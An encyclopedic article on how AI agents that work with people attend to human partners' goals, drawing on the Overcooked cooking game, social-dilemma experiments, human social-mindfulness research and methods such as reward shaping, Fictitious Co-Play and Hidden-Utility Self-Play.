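# Awareness of human goals and intentions in AI systems that interact with people

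## What it means to attend to another person's goals

When people work together, they keep some track of what the others are trying to do and adjust their own actions to fit. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now share tasks with people as game partners, robots and assistants that answer written requests. Such a system can do its part of a task well without taking account of what the person is trying to achieve. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how to fix it.

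Much of the research uses a cooking game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many onion soups as they can before time runs out. Suppose the human cook puts onions on the counter so that an AI agent on the other side can drop them into the pot without walking anywhere. The agent ignores them and fetches its own from the onion dispenser. The pair still deliver soup, but more slowly. Most onlookers would say that the agent paid no attention to its partner, though it is less clear exactly what it failed to do.

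### The kitchen, and how an agent learns to cook

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this kitchen for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, with only onions, dishes and soups. A cook puts three onions in a pot, waits 20 time steps, pours the soup into a dish and carries it to a serving area. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Each soup served earns both cooks 20 points. The five layouts present different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks keep colliding, and in another neither cook can serve a soup alone. In the layout called Counter Circuit, the strategy that is hard to spot is passing onions over the counter. The game is still used in research, and the experiments in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity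 to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026) again pair agents with recruited human players.

Agents usually learn the game by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. In this kitchen, the policy selects one of the six actions based on where the cooks stand, what they hold and what each pot contains. The 20 points per soup are a task reward, which depends only on results in the task, regardless of what happened between the partners. The agent earns the same 20 points whether it used the human's onions or its own.

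Training usually aims beyond the next reward, at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a soup that arrives after 30 further steps adds about 14.8 points to the return, and one that arrives after 50 adds about 12.1. The walk to the dispenser therefore lowers the agent's return by delaying the soup. If using the onions on the counter would bring the soup sooner, a policy that used them would get a higher return, and training should favour it.

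It can do so only if the agent has met a partner who leaves onions there. In self-play, a common method, the agent trains with copies of itself. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which proposes a successor to the game, describes self-play as learning a policy for the entire team. The copies have the same habits, so if none of them ever uses the counter, the policy gets almost no practice with onions lying on it. *OvercookedV2* attributes much of the trouble in the original game to such gaps, because a partner who moves or times things slightly differently brings the agent into unfamiliar states, where it may fail entirely. It therefore judges the game a poor test of zero-shot cooperation, which means working with a partner never met in training. On this account, the agent may ignore the onions because its training did not cover that situation, rather than because of any particular inability to take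 people into account.

### Goals, intentions and favours

A goal is the state of affairs a person wants to bring about, and an intention is the plan the person has committed to for reaching it. Two cooks can share a goal and still get in each other's way if one misjudges the other's plan, as an example from Carroll and colleagues shows. A human cook stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while an AI agent faces a second pot that is not yet full. The fastest plan is for the human to turn around and add an onion to that pot while the agent fetches a dish and serves the soup. But the human is evidently following the second-best plan and is about to pick up a dish. An agent that assumes its partner will act optimally also heads for the dishes, so both do the same job and the second pot remains unfilled.

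People also settle on different plans. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played the game with four different agents, and their conventions (habits about who does what) varied noticeably. An agent that suits one player's habits may work very badly with another player. Players' goals can differ too. One of the kitchens in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) allows two dishes made from different ingredients, so one cook may be working towards a dish that the other has not started on.

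An agent that puts onions out for a partner seems to be doing a favour, which may be reciprocal or altruistic. A reciprocating agent helps partners who help it and gives less help to those who refuse. An altruist helps at a cost to itself, whatever the partner has done. Reciprocity can also be instrumental, meaning that the agent keeps it up only because it benefits later. An onlooker cannot tell instrumental reciprocity from the sincere kind while both partners expect to keep meeting. A final round that both know to be final would distinguish them, because the instrumental partner would have nothing left to gain by returning a favour. Reinforcement learning can readily produce instrumental reciprocity, because a partner's future help increases the agent's cumulative reward.

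The standard cooking game cannot separate any of these, because each soup rewards both cooks equally. The cook who passes an onion gives nothing up and gains as much as the one who receives it. To observe generosity, researchers need a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but both do better if both cooperate. University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026) reports an experiment close to this pattern, with more than 100,000 people in 125 countries. Each participant was paired with a stranger and could take 100 dollars or settle for 70. If both settled for 70, the researchers gave 400 dollars to the fight against global warming, so the common gain went to the climate and not to the players. Worldwide, 69% of people cooperated, though they expected only 47% of others to. The strangers could not respond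 to each other's choices, so they could not have been repaying each other. But altruism alone does not explain the result, because people who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves.

### Noticing, inferring and acting

A machine that works with people needs three abilities to be socially aware: noticing that a partner is pursuing a goal, inferring what that goal is, and adjusting its own behavior accordingly. The agent that walks past the onions to the dispenser may lack any of these, and its walk looks the same in each case. Its policy may treat the human as a moving obstacle. It may respond to what the human is doing, but as if the human had put the onions down only to free their hands. Or it may infer the goal correctly and still fetch its own onion.

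Experimenters can distinguish failures to notice a person's goals, infer them, and act on them. If they replace the purposeful person with one who wanders at random and the agent's moves don't change, the agent is not noticing the person's goals. If its moves change but suit the wrong plan, the inference is wrong. If the agent can state the person's plan but acts against it, the failure is in acting on the inference. This last failure matters most for language models, because they can state the plan when asked.

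Good behavior does not prove that a system has inferred a person's goals correctly. A policy that always takes the nearest onion would look considerate when it picked up the ones on the counter, but it would also take an onion that the human still wanted and had put down for a moment to free a hand.

Psychologists drew a similar distinction before it came up with machines. In *Social mindfulness*, van Doesum, van Lange and van Lange (2013) introduced a concept of everyday consideration that requires both the skill "to see it" and the will "to do it". Skill covers noticing and inferring, while will affects whether conduct changes. *Academic Social Comparison and Social Mindfulness* points out that even a correct reading of someone's situation may not lead to a decision that accommodates it.

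### How considerate people are

Social mindfulness makes a useful human baseline because the test for it is simple. One person picks first from, say, three green apples and one red, and a second person then picks from what remains. If the first person takes the red apple, the second has no real choice, but taking a green one leaves both colours. *Social mindfulness is normative when costs are low, but rapidly declines* (Engel and Van Lange, 2021) reports that 60–70% of people usually leave the choice open in laboratory studies.

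The often-quoted figure of 70% considerate choices is near the top of the range researchers have found. In *Social mindfulness and prosociality vary across the globe*, Van Doesum, Murphy and colleagues (2021) tested 8,354 people, mostly young adults, in 31 countries and regions. The share of considerate choices ranged from 46.2% in Indonesia to 72.0% in Japan.

These percentages also need a baseline. Someone choosing at random from three green apples and one red would take a green one 75% of the time, and some people prefer green apples. Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *One size fits all?*, therefore had participants choose both with a partner waiting and with nobody choosing after them. Correcting for people's own preferences can make a large difference. In an earlier experiment that Engel and Van Lange describe, 63% of people took the duplicated apple, but only 36% remained after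 the researchers removed those who would have preferred it anyway.

People also show less consideration when it costs them even a little money. Engel and Van Lange turned the apple choice into a game for money with 30 first movers. If the first mover left the second player a choice, the first mover earned 6 tokens and the second could earn 6 too. If the first mover removed the choice, the second player earned only 3. When removing the choice earned the first mover nothing extra, 28 of the 30 left it open. When it earned one extra token, 14 left it open, and when it earned two, 9 did.

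How long people held out had no detectable link to their scores on a perspective-taking questionnaire, but it did correlate with their social value orientation. This is the weight a person gives another's payoff relative to their own, expressed as an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). Engel and Van Lange conclude that will, not skill, determines how long people hold out. But their game was bound to favour that answer, because it listed everyone's payoffs and left the first mover little to work out. Skill should matter more when people have to infer a partner's goals, as in a kitchen with a partner who doesn't speak.

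Who the other person is also matters. *Mindful minds* (Overhaus, van Buuren and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which football players left more choice to teammates than to members of a rival team, even though nobody received any of the objects.

Whether people expect generosity to be returned depends on the relationship. By 15 months, according to *Infants expect some degree of positive and negative reciprocity between strangers*, babies expect someone who has received a kindness at least not to respond with harm. Chen and Saxe (2026), in *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships*, studied adults' expectations in six experiments with 599 people in the United States. In the first, participants read about small generous acts, such as buying the coffee at a work meeting, and rated on a seven-point scale what the two characters would expect next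 time.

| What participants knew of the relationship | The other person does it next time | The same person does it again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| Equal power and status | 4.75 | 4.49 |
| Unequal power and status | 3.48 | 5.25 |

People expected equals to return a favour. When the two people differed in rank, they expected the same person to keep giving, and a second experiment found this equally whether the giver ranked higher or lower. The table shows a clear preference for precedent in unequal relationships but only a slight preference for repayment between equals. The preference for repayment grew when observers had to pick one outcome, with about 80% of choices favouring repayment between equals. It weakened when participants played for money themselves, with simulated partners. The fitted estimates suggest that, after a smooth first meeting, players repeated the same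 roles roughly four times in five with a partner of different rank and a little over half the time with an equal. Chen and Saxe suggest that reciprocity between equals may be a weaker expectation than earlier researchers assumed.

These experiments did not involve machines, so they do not establish what people expect of one. They do give a reason not to build an agent that returns every favour. Someone who gives an assistant the same chore each morning may expect it to keep doing that chore rather than take turns. *How taking turns communicates desired equality in social relationships*, an earlier study by the same pair, found that people took returned favours as a sign that two parties were equals, and expected people to return favours to show that they wanted to be equals. An agent that always repaid favours could therefore convey a claim to equal standing that its designers did not intend.

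### Five views of the onions on the counter

Some researchers blame the task reward, which agents earn only for making soup, and would also reward them for considering their partner. Carroll and colleagues instead recommend training agents alongside models of how people actually play. Others hold that the machine must infer the person's goal, starting out uncertain and revising its estimate as the person acts and speaks. Still others respond that a person's behaviour often leaves the goal unclear, so a machine in doubt should ask. Some critics argue that machines should not imitate human social behaviour at all.

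## The view that the task reward is the cause

An agent that walks past its partner's onions may be doing exactly what it was rewarded for in training. People who blame the task reward start from this possibility and base their argument on how training works.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, and in the kitchen the return counts only soups. The human partner has no term in that sum. They come into the calculation at a single point, the probability that the agent's action a in situation s leads to a next situation s′:

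P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_H(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here b is a move the human might make, π_H(b | s) is the probability that they make it, and T is the probability that the two moves together produce s′. Summing over the human's possible moves gives probabilities of the same form as those for a slippery floor. The human's goal can influence training only through the moves they make, and only where those moves change the number of soups. If a considerate policy and an inconsiderate one earn the same return, training does not favour either.

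On this view, agents are indifferent by default, and designers have to add anything better. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call unmodified agents "selfish and solipsistic" and cite many experiments in which such agents failed to cooperate in social dilemmas until researchers changed them. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, Shapira and Azaria (2022) say that predicting people's actions without considering what they want is like predicting the words of an answer without looking at the question.

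The argument has two limits. Treating the partner as part of the environment is exact only while the partner's habits stay fixed, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) shows in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, and it fails when both parties are learning. People adapt to their partners, so π_H shifts as the agent changes. A pure reward maximiser can also have a reason to learn to recognise the human's goal. In a kitchen with two possible dishes, for example, an agent wastes less time if it recognises which one the human has started. The argument therefore implies indifference only where considering the human's goal doesn't increase reward, or where the agent never discovers during training that it does.

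### How an agent gives up passing onions

The onions on the counter show how an agent can fail to find out. Suppose that an agent doing all the cooking itself delivers 4 soups in a short game. If it passes onions across the counter instead, the pair deliver 6 soups when the partner joins in and cooks them, but only 1 when the partner does not. If p is the chance that the partner joins in, passing pays when

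6p + 1(1 − p) > 4, which means p > 0.6.

Early in training, the partner is also a beginner and moves almost at random. To join in, it would have to walk to the counter, pick up an onion, carry it to the pot and drop it in, which random moves seldom achieve. Even if the partner joined in half the time, passing would average 3.5 soups, below the 4 from cooking alone. The algorithm therefore makes passing less likely. Fewer onions then reach the counter, so the partner gets less practice at collecting them and p falls further. By the time both agents can cook well, the partner has still not learned to respond when the agent occasionally tries passing. At p = 0.1, passing averages 1.5 soups, so the agent stops trying it again.

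Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (2012), formally define this trap as a shadowed equilibrium. An equilibrium is a joint plan that neither party can improve on by changing only their own part. Another plan shadows it if the worst result of one party departing from the equilibrium is lower than the worst result of one party departing from the other plan. Passing onions to a partner who cooks them is an equilibrium worth 6 soups, but the total drops to 1 if the partner stops joining in. Cooking alone beside a partner who is ready to help shadows this equilibrium, because no single change of plan leaves the pair with fewer than 4 soups.

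Their main example is the climbing game, in which two agents each choose a, b or c and both receive the same payoff. If both choose a, they each get 11, the best result, but a combined with b gives −30. Two b's give 7, two c's give 5, and c never gives less than 0. Against a partner choosing at random, a averages −6.33, b averages −5.67 and c averages 1.67, so early experience favours c. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials with ordinary Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. The agents ended up on the best joint action in only 16% of trials.

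With the same payoffs, two other learning rules found the best joint action in every trial. An optimistic learner raises its estimate of an action after a good result and ignores bad results, on the assumption that they came from the partner's experimenting. A hysteretic learner also lowers its estimates after bad results, but more slowly than it raises them after good ones. In the kitchen, an optimistic learner would estimate that passing is worth 6 soups after a single successful relay.

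This result counts against the reward explanation when partners share their reward. The best outcome already had the highest payoff, but the ordinary learners missed it because of what they experienced during training. Adding concern for the partner would not have helped either, because when both cooks earn the same points, giving weight to the partner's points multiplies every return by the same number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

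Adding a bonus for passing could help. If the partner has a 50% chance of joining in, passing earns on average half a soup less than cooking alone, so a bonus worth slightly more than half a soup would keep the agent passing until its partner learned to respond. Rewards for teamwork or for following a norm apply this idea in practice. They work by changing what the agent tries, since the soup reward already favours the relay.

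Optimistic learners can also overvalue cooperation with human partners. If a person joins in 40% of the time, passing is worth 3 soups on average, but the optimistic learner still values it at 6. Matignon and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they made one of the climbing game's payoffs random. The optimistic learners' success rate fell from 100% to 7%, and the hysteretic learners' rate fell to 82%. Their agents could not observe each other's actions, but a kitchen agent can see where its partner is going, so it could learn to pass onions only when someone is there to take them.

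### When helping has a price

The reward explanation is much stronger in a social dilemma. Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. An agent that maximises its own payoff will therefore defect, and better training or more varied partners will only make it do so more reliably.

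Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose the partner cooperates until first betrayed and defects for ever afterwards, a strategy known as grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 in every round, while one that defects earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round. With discount factor γ, cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which means γ ≥ 0.5.

Garrido-Merchán calculates that in this example cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting about 5.67 at γ = 0.4, while at γ = 0.6 cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. A researcher who finds defection at the first setting and cooperation at the second has therefore measured the threshold and learned nothing about the agent's character. Against tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, the threshold rises to 2/3 because the punishment lasts only one round. At γ = 0.6 the best reply to tit-for-tat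 is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 7.81, slightly more than the 7.5 from steady cooperation.

This cooperation is instrumental reciprocity, so it should stop in a final round that the agent can predict. Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making*, observed this in the Trust Game. In each of five turns, an investor receives ten coins and sends some to a trustee, who receives three times that number and decides how many to send back. Most of their agents learned, as trustee, to keep nearly everything on the last turn, when the investor could no longer respond, and many of the human players did the same.

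Duggins and colleagues then gave some agents a reward that also counted the other player's coins and subtracted a penalty for inequality. These agents were less likely to defect on the last turn, by 34 percentage points in a neural-network design and by 22 in a design based on stored memories. Among the people, those who said they had tried to get a high score for both players defected less often than the rest, by 16 points. Changing the reward therefore changed behaviour on the one turn where self-interest gave no reason to be generous. However, the prosocial agents' overall play was no closer to that of the prosocial people than the selfish agents' play was.

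### Putting the partner's payoff into the reward

The simplest such change is to give the agent a fixed social value orientation. With angle θ, the agent maximises

U = own payoff × cos θ + partner's payoff × sin θ.

In the one-shot dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's own payoff from 5 to 3 and raises the partner's from 0 to 3. The agent loses 2 and the partner gains 3, so cooperating is worthwhile if tan θ is at least 2/3, or θ is at least about 34°. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff only from 1 to 0 and raises the partner's from 1 to 5, so it is worthwhile if tan θ is at least 1/4, or θ is at least about 14°.

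An agent at 20° will therefore help a partner who defects and exploit one who cooperates, which is the reverse of reciprocity. No other angle produces reciprocity in this game either. Below 14° the agent always defects. Above 34° it always cooperates, so anyone who notices can exploit it. Weighting another's payoff changes how generous an agent is, but its generosity depends on how much good a favour would do, not on whether the partner has earned it.

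Inequity aversion comes closer. In the model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them differently depending on who is ahead:

U = own − α × max(partner's − own, 0) − β × max(own − partner's, 0)

The weight α measures envy at being behind, and β measures guilt at being ahead. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5β by defecting, so it cooperates when β is at least 0.4. If the partner defects, the agent gets −5α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects whatever the value of β.

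| Agent in the one-shot dilemma | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (0°) | Defects | Defects |
| Social value orientation of 20° | Defects | Cooperates |
| Social value orientation of 45° | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Inequity-averse, guilt weight 0.5 | Cooperates | Defects |

The inequity-averse agent is a conditional cooperator, but two such agents can settle on mutual defection as easily as on mutual cooperation, because payoffs of 1 each are as equal as payoffs of 3 each. With both weights at 0.5, an agent unsure of its partner should cooperate only if the chance of cooperation in return exceeds 0.875. A partner that plays at random in early training cooperates far less often than that. Changing the reward has turned the dilemma into a problem like the onion relay, where a good joint outcome exists but the agents learn from early experience to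 avoid it.

Both ideas have still worked in richer games. Much of the research uses Clean Up, in which five players earn points by picking apples in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a river, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow. Any player can clean it, but cleaning takes time away from picking apples. According to Hughes and colleagues, a penalty for earning more than the others was among the first changes that got agents to cooperate in this game. In another experiment they describe, agents tried to keep a set ratio between their own and others' earnings. Groups whose members had different target ratios earned more in total than groups whose members all had the same one.

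### Rewarding conduct

A social reward can measure things other than payoffs. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), Eccles, Hughes and colleagues rewarded agents for treating others as others treated them. Tit-for-tat requires a clear move to copy, but the only actions in a game like Clean Up are steps, turns and sprays of water. The researchers therefore trained agents called imitators to match the "niceness" of a selfish agent, called the innovator.

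The niceness of an action was the difference it made to the other party's prospects. A neural network estimated the imitator's expected return after the innovator's action, and subtracted the return it would have expected without knowing which action the innovator took. A running total N, in which older actions counted for less, summarised each agent's recent conduct. The imitator then received an extra reward of

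−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

so that it lost reward by being much nicer or much less nice than its partner. The innovator's own reward remained purely selfish, but it now had a reason to behave well, because the imitators would soon copy any bad behaviour.

In the game Clean Up, a group of one innovator and four imitators cleaned and earned far more than five selfish agents. Eccles and colleagues then filled the game with copies of an innovator that had learned to clean, and let them continue learning without imitators. Cleaning and earnings soon fell. The innovator had cooperated as a means to earn more, although the imitators' reward gave them a separate reason to reciprocate.

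The method did less well in Coins, a two-player game in which picking up a coin of the other player's colour earns one point and takes two from the other player. Imitators improved on selfish play but did not match an older method that switched between a cooperative and a selfish strategy, both worked out in advance. Eccles and colleagues thought the older method's responses were clearer, and so easier for the selfish partner to learn from.

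The more recent model by Hughes and colleagues rewards agents for their reputation. Each agent earns its apples and also receives

−a × max(c̄ − c, 0) − b × max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is how much it has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. They drew a from between 2.4 and 3.0 and b from between 0.16 and 0.20, so falling behind the group costs an agent about fifteen times as much as doing more than its share.

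They also ran the game with 120 people in groups of five, which earlier studies of learning agents in Clean Up had not done. Every group played seven rounds in which each player had their own colour and could see how much everyone had recently cleaned, and seven in which the other players all looked alike and their contributions were hidden. Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they could identify each other. Both also took turns cleaning the river, although they could have divided it into territories.

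The match supports the model as an account of how groups behave, but it is weaker evidence about machines that work with people. The agents played only with other agents. Hughes and colleagues also specified for the agents from the start that cleaning was the behavior that counted, which they list as a limitation. The turn-taking does not require any insight into the others' plans either. They explain that the apples soon thin out when a cleaner leaves the river, so an agent in the orchard can learn from its own harvest when to go and clean.

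Reputation can also produce cooperation with no change to the reward. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 50 agents that could each give up 1 unit of payoff to give another agent 10. Agents learning separately usually struggle to cooperate in this game, because the giver only loses by giving. The study gave each agent a public reputation and set a norm for updating it. Under a strict norm called Stern-Judging, an agent earns a good reputation by helping those in good standing and refusing those in bad standing. Cooperation then reached high levels, and a majority group of 45 and a minority group of 5 shared the benefits fairly. Under some other norms, the agents often cooperated in ways that benefited only the majority. Each agent still learned only from its own payoff, so the better behaviour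 came from an environment in which a partner's standing affected that payoff.

### Who chooses the weights?

One complaint about all these formulas is that someone has to pick the numbers. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often choose such terms by hand, using their knowledge of what will help an agent succeed at a particular task, and Eccles and colleagues tuned the strength of their imitation reward separately for each game. The exact number does not always matter, since any guilt weight above 0.4 produces the same choices in the dilemma above. But the threshold depends on the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator earned 9 instead of 5, the guilt weight would have to reach about 0.67, so an agent with a weight of 0.5 would cooperate in the original dilemma but defect in this one.

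Shapira and Azaria tried to derive the weight. Their agent maximises w times its own payoff plus 1 − w times the human's, with

w = 1 − ρ/μ

where ρ is the correlation between the two parties' payoffs and μ is the accuracy of the agent's model of the human. The reasoning is that people depart from any model of them, usually in directions that suit themselves, so an agent that plans partly for the human's benefit will be wrong less often. With ρ at 0.3 and μ at 0.6, each party's payoff gets half the weight. Shapira and Azaria tested the agent with several hundred people in two games, one about passing on a narrow road and one about cleaning up dirt. It earned more for itself than any of the agents they compared it with.

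This answers the charge of arbitrariness by abandoning sincere concern for the human. Shapira and Azaria say that their agent is still selfish and considers the human only because doing so benefits it. When the two parties' payoffs are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the human's payoff gets no weight. The formula also depends on a guess that the model of the human becomes half as accurate when the agent plans purely for itself.

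Simulated evolution might set the weights instead. In one experiment that Hughes and colleagues describe, researchers let it adjust agents' social motives. Altruistic motives did not evolve when selection depended on each agent's own reward, but they could when the members of a group succeeded or failed together. With this method, the designer chooses the criterion for selection rather than the weights. Even a designer who leaves the reward unchanged must choose the discount factor, which determines whether a selfish agent cooperates.

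### Rewards without understanding

A more serious objection is that an agent can earn all of these rewards without understanding anyone. The reputation term is highest when everyone cleans equally, even if nobody cleans. An agent rewarded for each onion it passes could cover the counter with onions while its partner is looking for a dish. The niceness network of Eccles and colleagues comes closer to measuring another agent's interests, but it learns only how the innovator's actions affect the imitator. The imitator then uses the same network to evaluate its own actions, on the assumption that whatever helps it would also help its partner. The method therefore requires both parties to have the same actions, observations and rewards, which rules it out for most relationships between a person and an assistant.

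Formulas that weight the partner's payoff seem to avoid the objection only when that payoff is known. An agent cannot raise someone's payoff for long while misreading what they want, and in the experiments the game supplies the payoff as a number. A person in a real kitchen has no such number. Unless the designer knows what the person is trying to achieve, the agent will maximise the designer's guess at their payoff.

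Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, build this uncertainty into their proposal. They imagine a team leader who spends weeks teaching an assistant how to treat her colleagues and abandons it when it keeps sending curt messages and assigning work unfairly. Each person in their model has a private type, meaning their preferences about how to do the shared work, and the agent should minimise its altruistic regret:

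R = Σ_t (partner's benchmark payoff − partner's actual payoff in round t)

The benchmark is what the partner would get in an efficient equilibrium of a single round. If there are several such equilibria, the benchmark comes from the one that gives the partner the least. In the onion relay the benchmark is 6 soups, so an agent incurs a regret of 2 each time it cooks alone.

To keep regret low, the agent first imitates how people in that population treat one another, for long enough to learn its partner's type. It then commits to a strategy whose best response is also good for the partner. Çelikok and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's expected regret, provided that people adapt sensibly to whatever they face and can already cooperate with each other. They report no experiments. The records of human behaviour the agent learns from must also include each person's type, so someone must already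 have established what those people wanted. The amount of data needed rises steeply with the length of the imitation phase. With two possible actions per round, lengthening the phase from 5 rounds to 10 raises one factor in the limit from 4,096 to about 4.2 million.

The measure also suits some situations better than others. In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, which gives the partner a payoff of 1. Two parties who always defect against each other therefore have an altruistic regret of zero, so a guarantee of low regret does not ensure the partner more than 1 per round. An agent could bring its altruistic regret below zero by always cooperating, but any selfish partner could exploit such an altruist.

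## The view that the training partners are the cause

Some researchers think the agent fails with people because it has only worked with itself. They see nothing wrong with the reward, since the cooks share it, so an agent that maximises points already has an incentive to work well with a person.

Self-play had already produced agents that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft without playing humans during training. Carroll and colleagues explain why the method can succeed in those games and fail in a cooperative kitchen game. When two players compete, a human who departs from the best play only helps the agent. In their example, the agent plans for 3 points and gets 7 because the human blunders. When the players share a reward, the same kind of mistake hurts both players. The agent picks the joint plan worth 8 points, the human does something else, and both get 1, the worst result available.

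### How copies settle on private habits

Picture a kitchen laid out as a ring, with a corridor around a central counter. Two cooks can share it smoothly if both walk clockwise or if both walk anticlockwise. Suppose either arrangement yields 6 soups, while cooks who walk in opposite directions block each other and deliver 1. If an agent walks clockwise with probability p and its partner is a copy, the average number of soups is

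6p² + 6(1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p) = 6 − 10p(1 − p)

The expected score in self-play is lowest, at 3.5 soups, when p, the probability that an agent walks clockwise, is 0.5, and it rises as p moves toward 0 or 1. A training run that starts at 0.51 will therefore drift up to 1, and one that starts at 0.49 will drift down to 0. Each finished agent delivers 6 soups when paired with its copy, but a clockwise agent paired with an anticlockwise one delivers only 1. Neither has learned to check which way its partner is walking, because the partner's direction never varied in training. When a person comes the other way, the agent treats them as an unfamiliar obstacle and not as someone following a different plan.

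The agents that Carroll and colleagues trained by self-play behaved much like this. In the ring kitchen, they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited for a person to empty it while the person was filling the other. Agents that communicate can develop even stranger conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, self-trained agents came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

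Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured how much these habits lower an agent's score with unfamiliar partners. They trained ten agents by plain self-play and scored each one with its copy and with the other nine. In the ring kitchen, the average score fell from 287 with a copy to 41 with the other agents. In a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone, it fell from 200 to 10. The agents in each group had the same reward and training method, and differed only in their random starting points.

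### Imitating people and mixing partners, 2019 to 2023

The best-known remedies date from these years, and newer papers mostly use them as baselines. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a partner that imitated a person. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, then trained a small neural network to predict each player's next move from the positions of cooks, onions, dishes and pots. This technique is called behaviour cloning. They used half of the recordings to build the training partner and the other half to build a stand-in human for testing.

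The agent then trained by reinforcement learning with the imitation as its partner. In all but one kitchen, the researchers had to begin with self-play and gradually introduce the imitation, because agents that started with a competent partner tended to let it do the cooking.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over plain self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) after the researchers removed games in which people mostly got in the agent's way to see what it would do, but just missed significance with those games included (p = 0.06). The gap was also smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around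 them, which the stand-in human could not do.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did without the recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they settle on different conventions by chance. It keeps three versions of each agent: untrained, trained to half its final score, and fully trained. It then freezes all 96 versions and trains a new agent to score as high as possible with partners drawn from this pool.

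The ring shows why a pool of partners should help. If half the partners walk each way, an agent that always walks clockwise averages 3.5 soups. An agent that first watches its partner and then follows averages 5.5, even after losing half a soup by watching. The agent now does better by watching its partner, and it cannot wait for the partners to adapt to it because they are frozen.

In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a population learning together, or with a model that imitated people. Participants also preferred it to each of these agents, though its advantage over the imitation-trained agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Adding beginners and half-trained partners to a training pool of experts more than doubled the agent's average deliveries with a simulated human, from 4.7 to 10.6.

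All of these partners still wanted only soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is a problem, using a kitchen that accepts onion soup and tomato soup. The tomatoes are far away, so every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook onions. When a person preferred tomatoes anyway, the agent trained with these partners dropped onions into the person's half-filled pot and made a worthless mixture.

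Their remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each partner in the pool a private reward:

R = w₁ × event₁ + w₂ × event₂ + …

The events include picking up an onion and serving a soup. The method draws their weights at random, so one partner may gain points for handling tomatoes while another may lose points for it. Each partner learns to maximise its private reward while playing with a companion that maximises the game's ordinary reward. The researchers keep the partners whose behaviour differs most and add an equal number of ordinary soup-making partners. They then train the final agent with these 36 partners to maximise the game's ordinary reward.

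With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 277.9 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 15.6. Sixty volunteers then played with the agents. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent correctly added tomatoes to a partner's tomato pot 1.41 times per game on average, while the three rival agents never did. When people cooked onions, the new agent scored about the same as the others. The method requires a designer to list the events people might care about, which is easier for a kitchen game than for a home.

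A fourth approach keeps the agent's own behaviour close to that of people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a method called piKL that combines an imitation of human play with a search for better moves. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(probability that a person would choose it) × exp(estimated value / λ)

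Suppose people walk clockwise 90% of the time, but the search estimates that walking anticlockwise is worth half a soup more. With λ at 1, the agent still walks clockwise about 85% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it walks anticlockwise about 94% of the time. Lowering λ therefore makes the agent rely more on the search's estimates and less on human habits.

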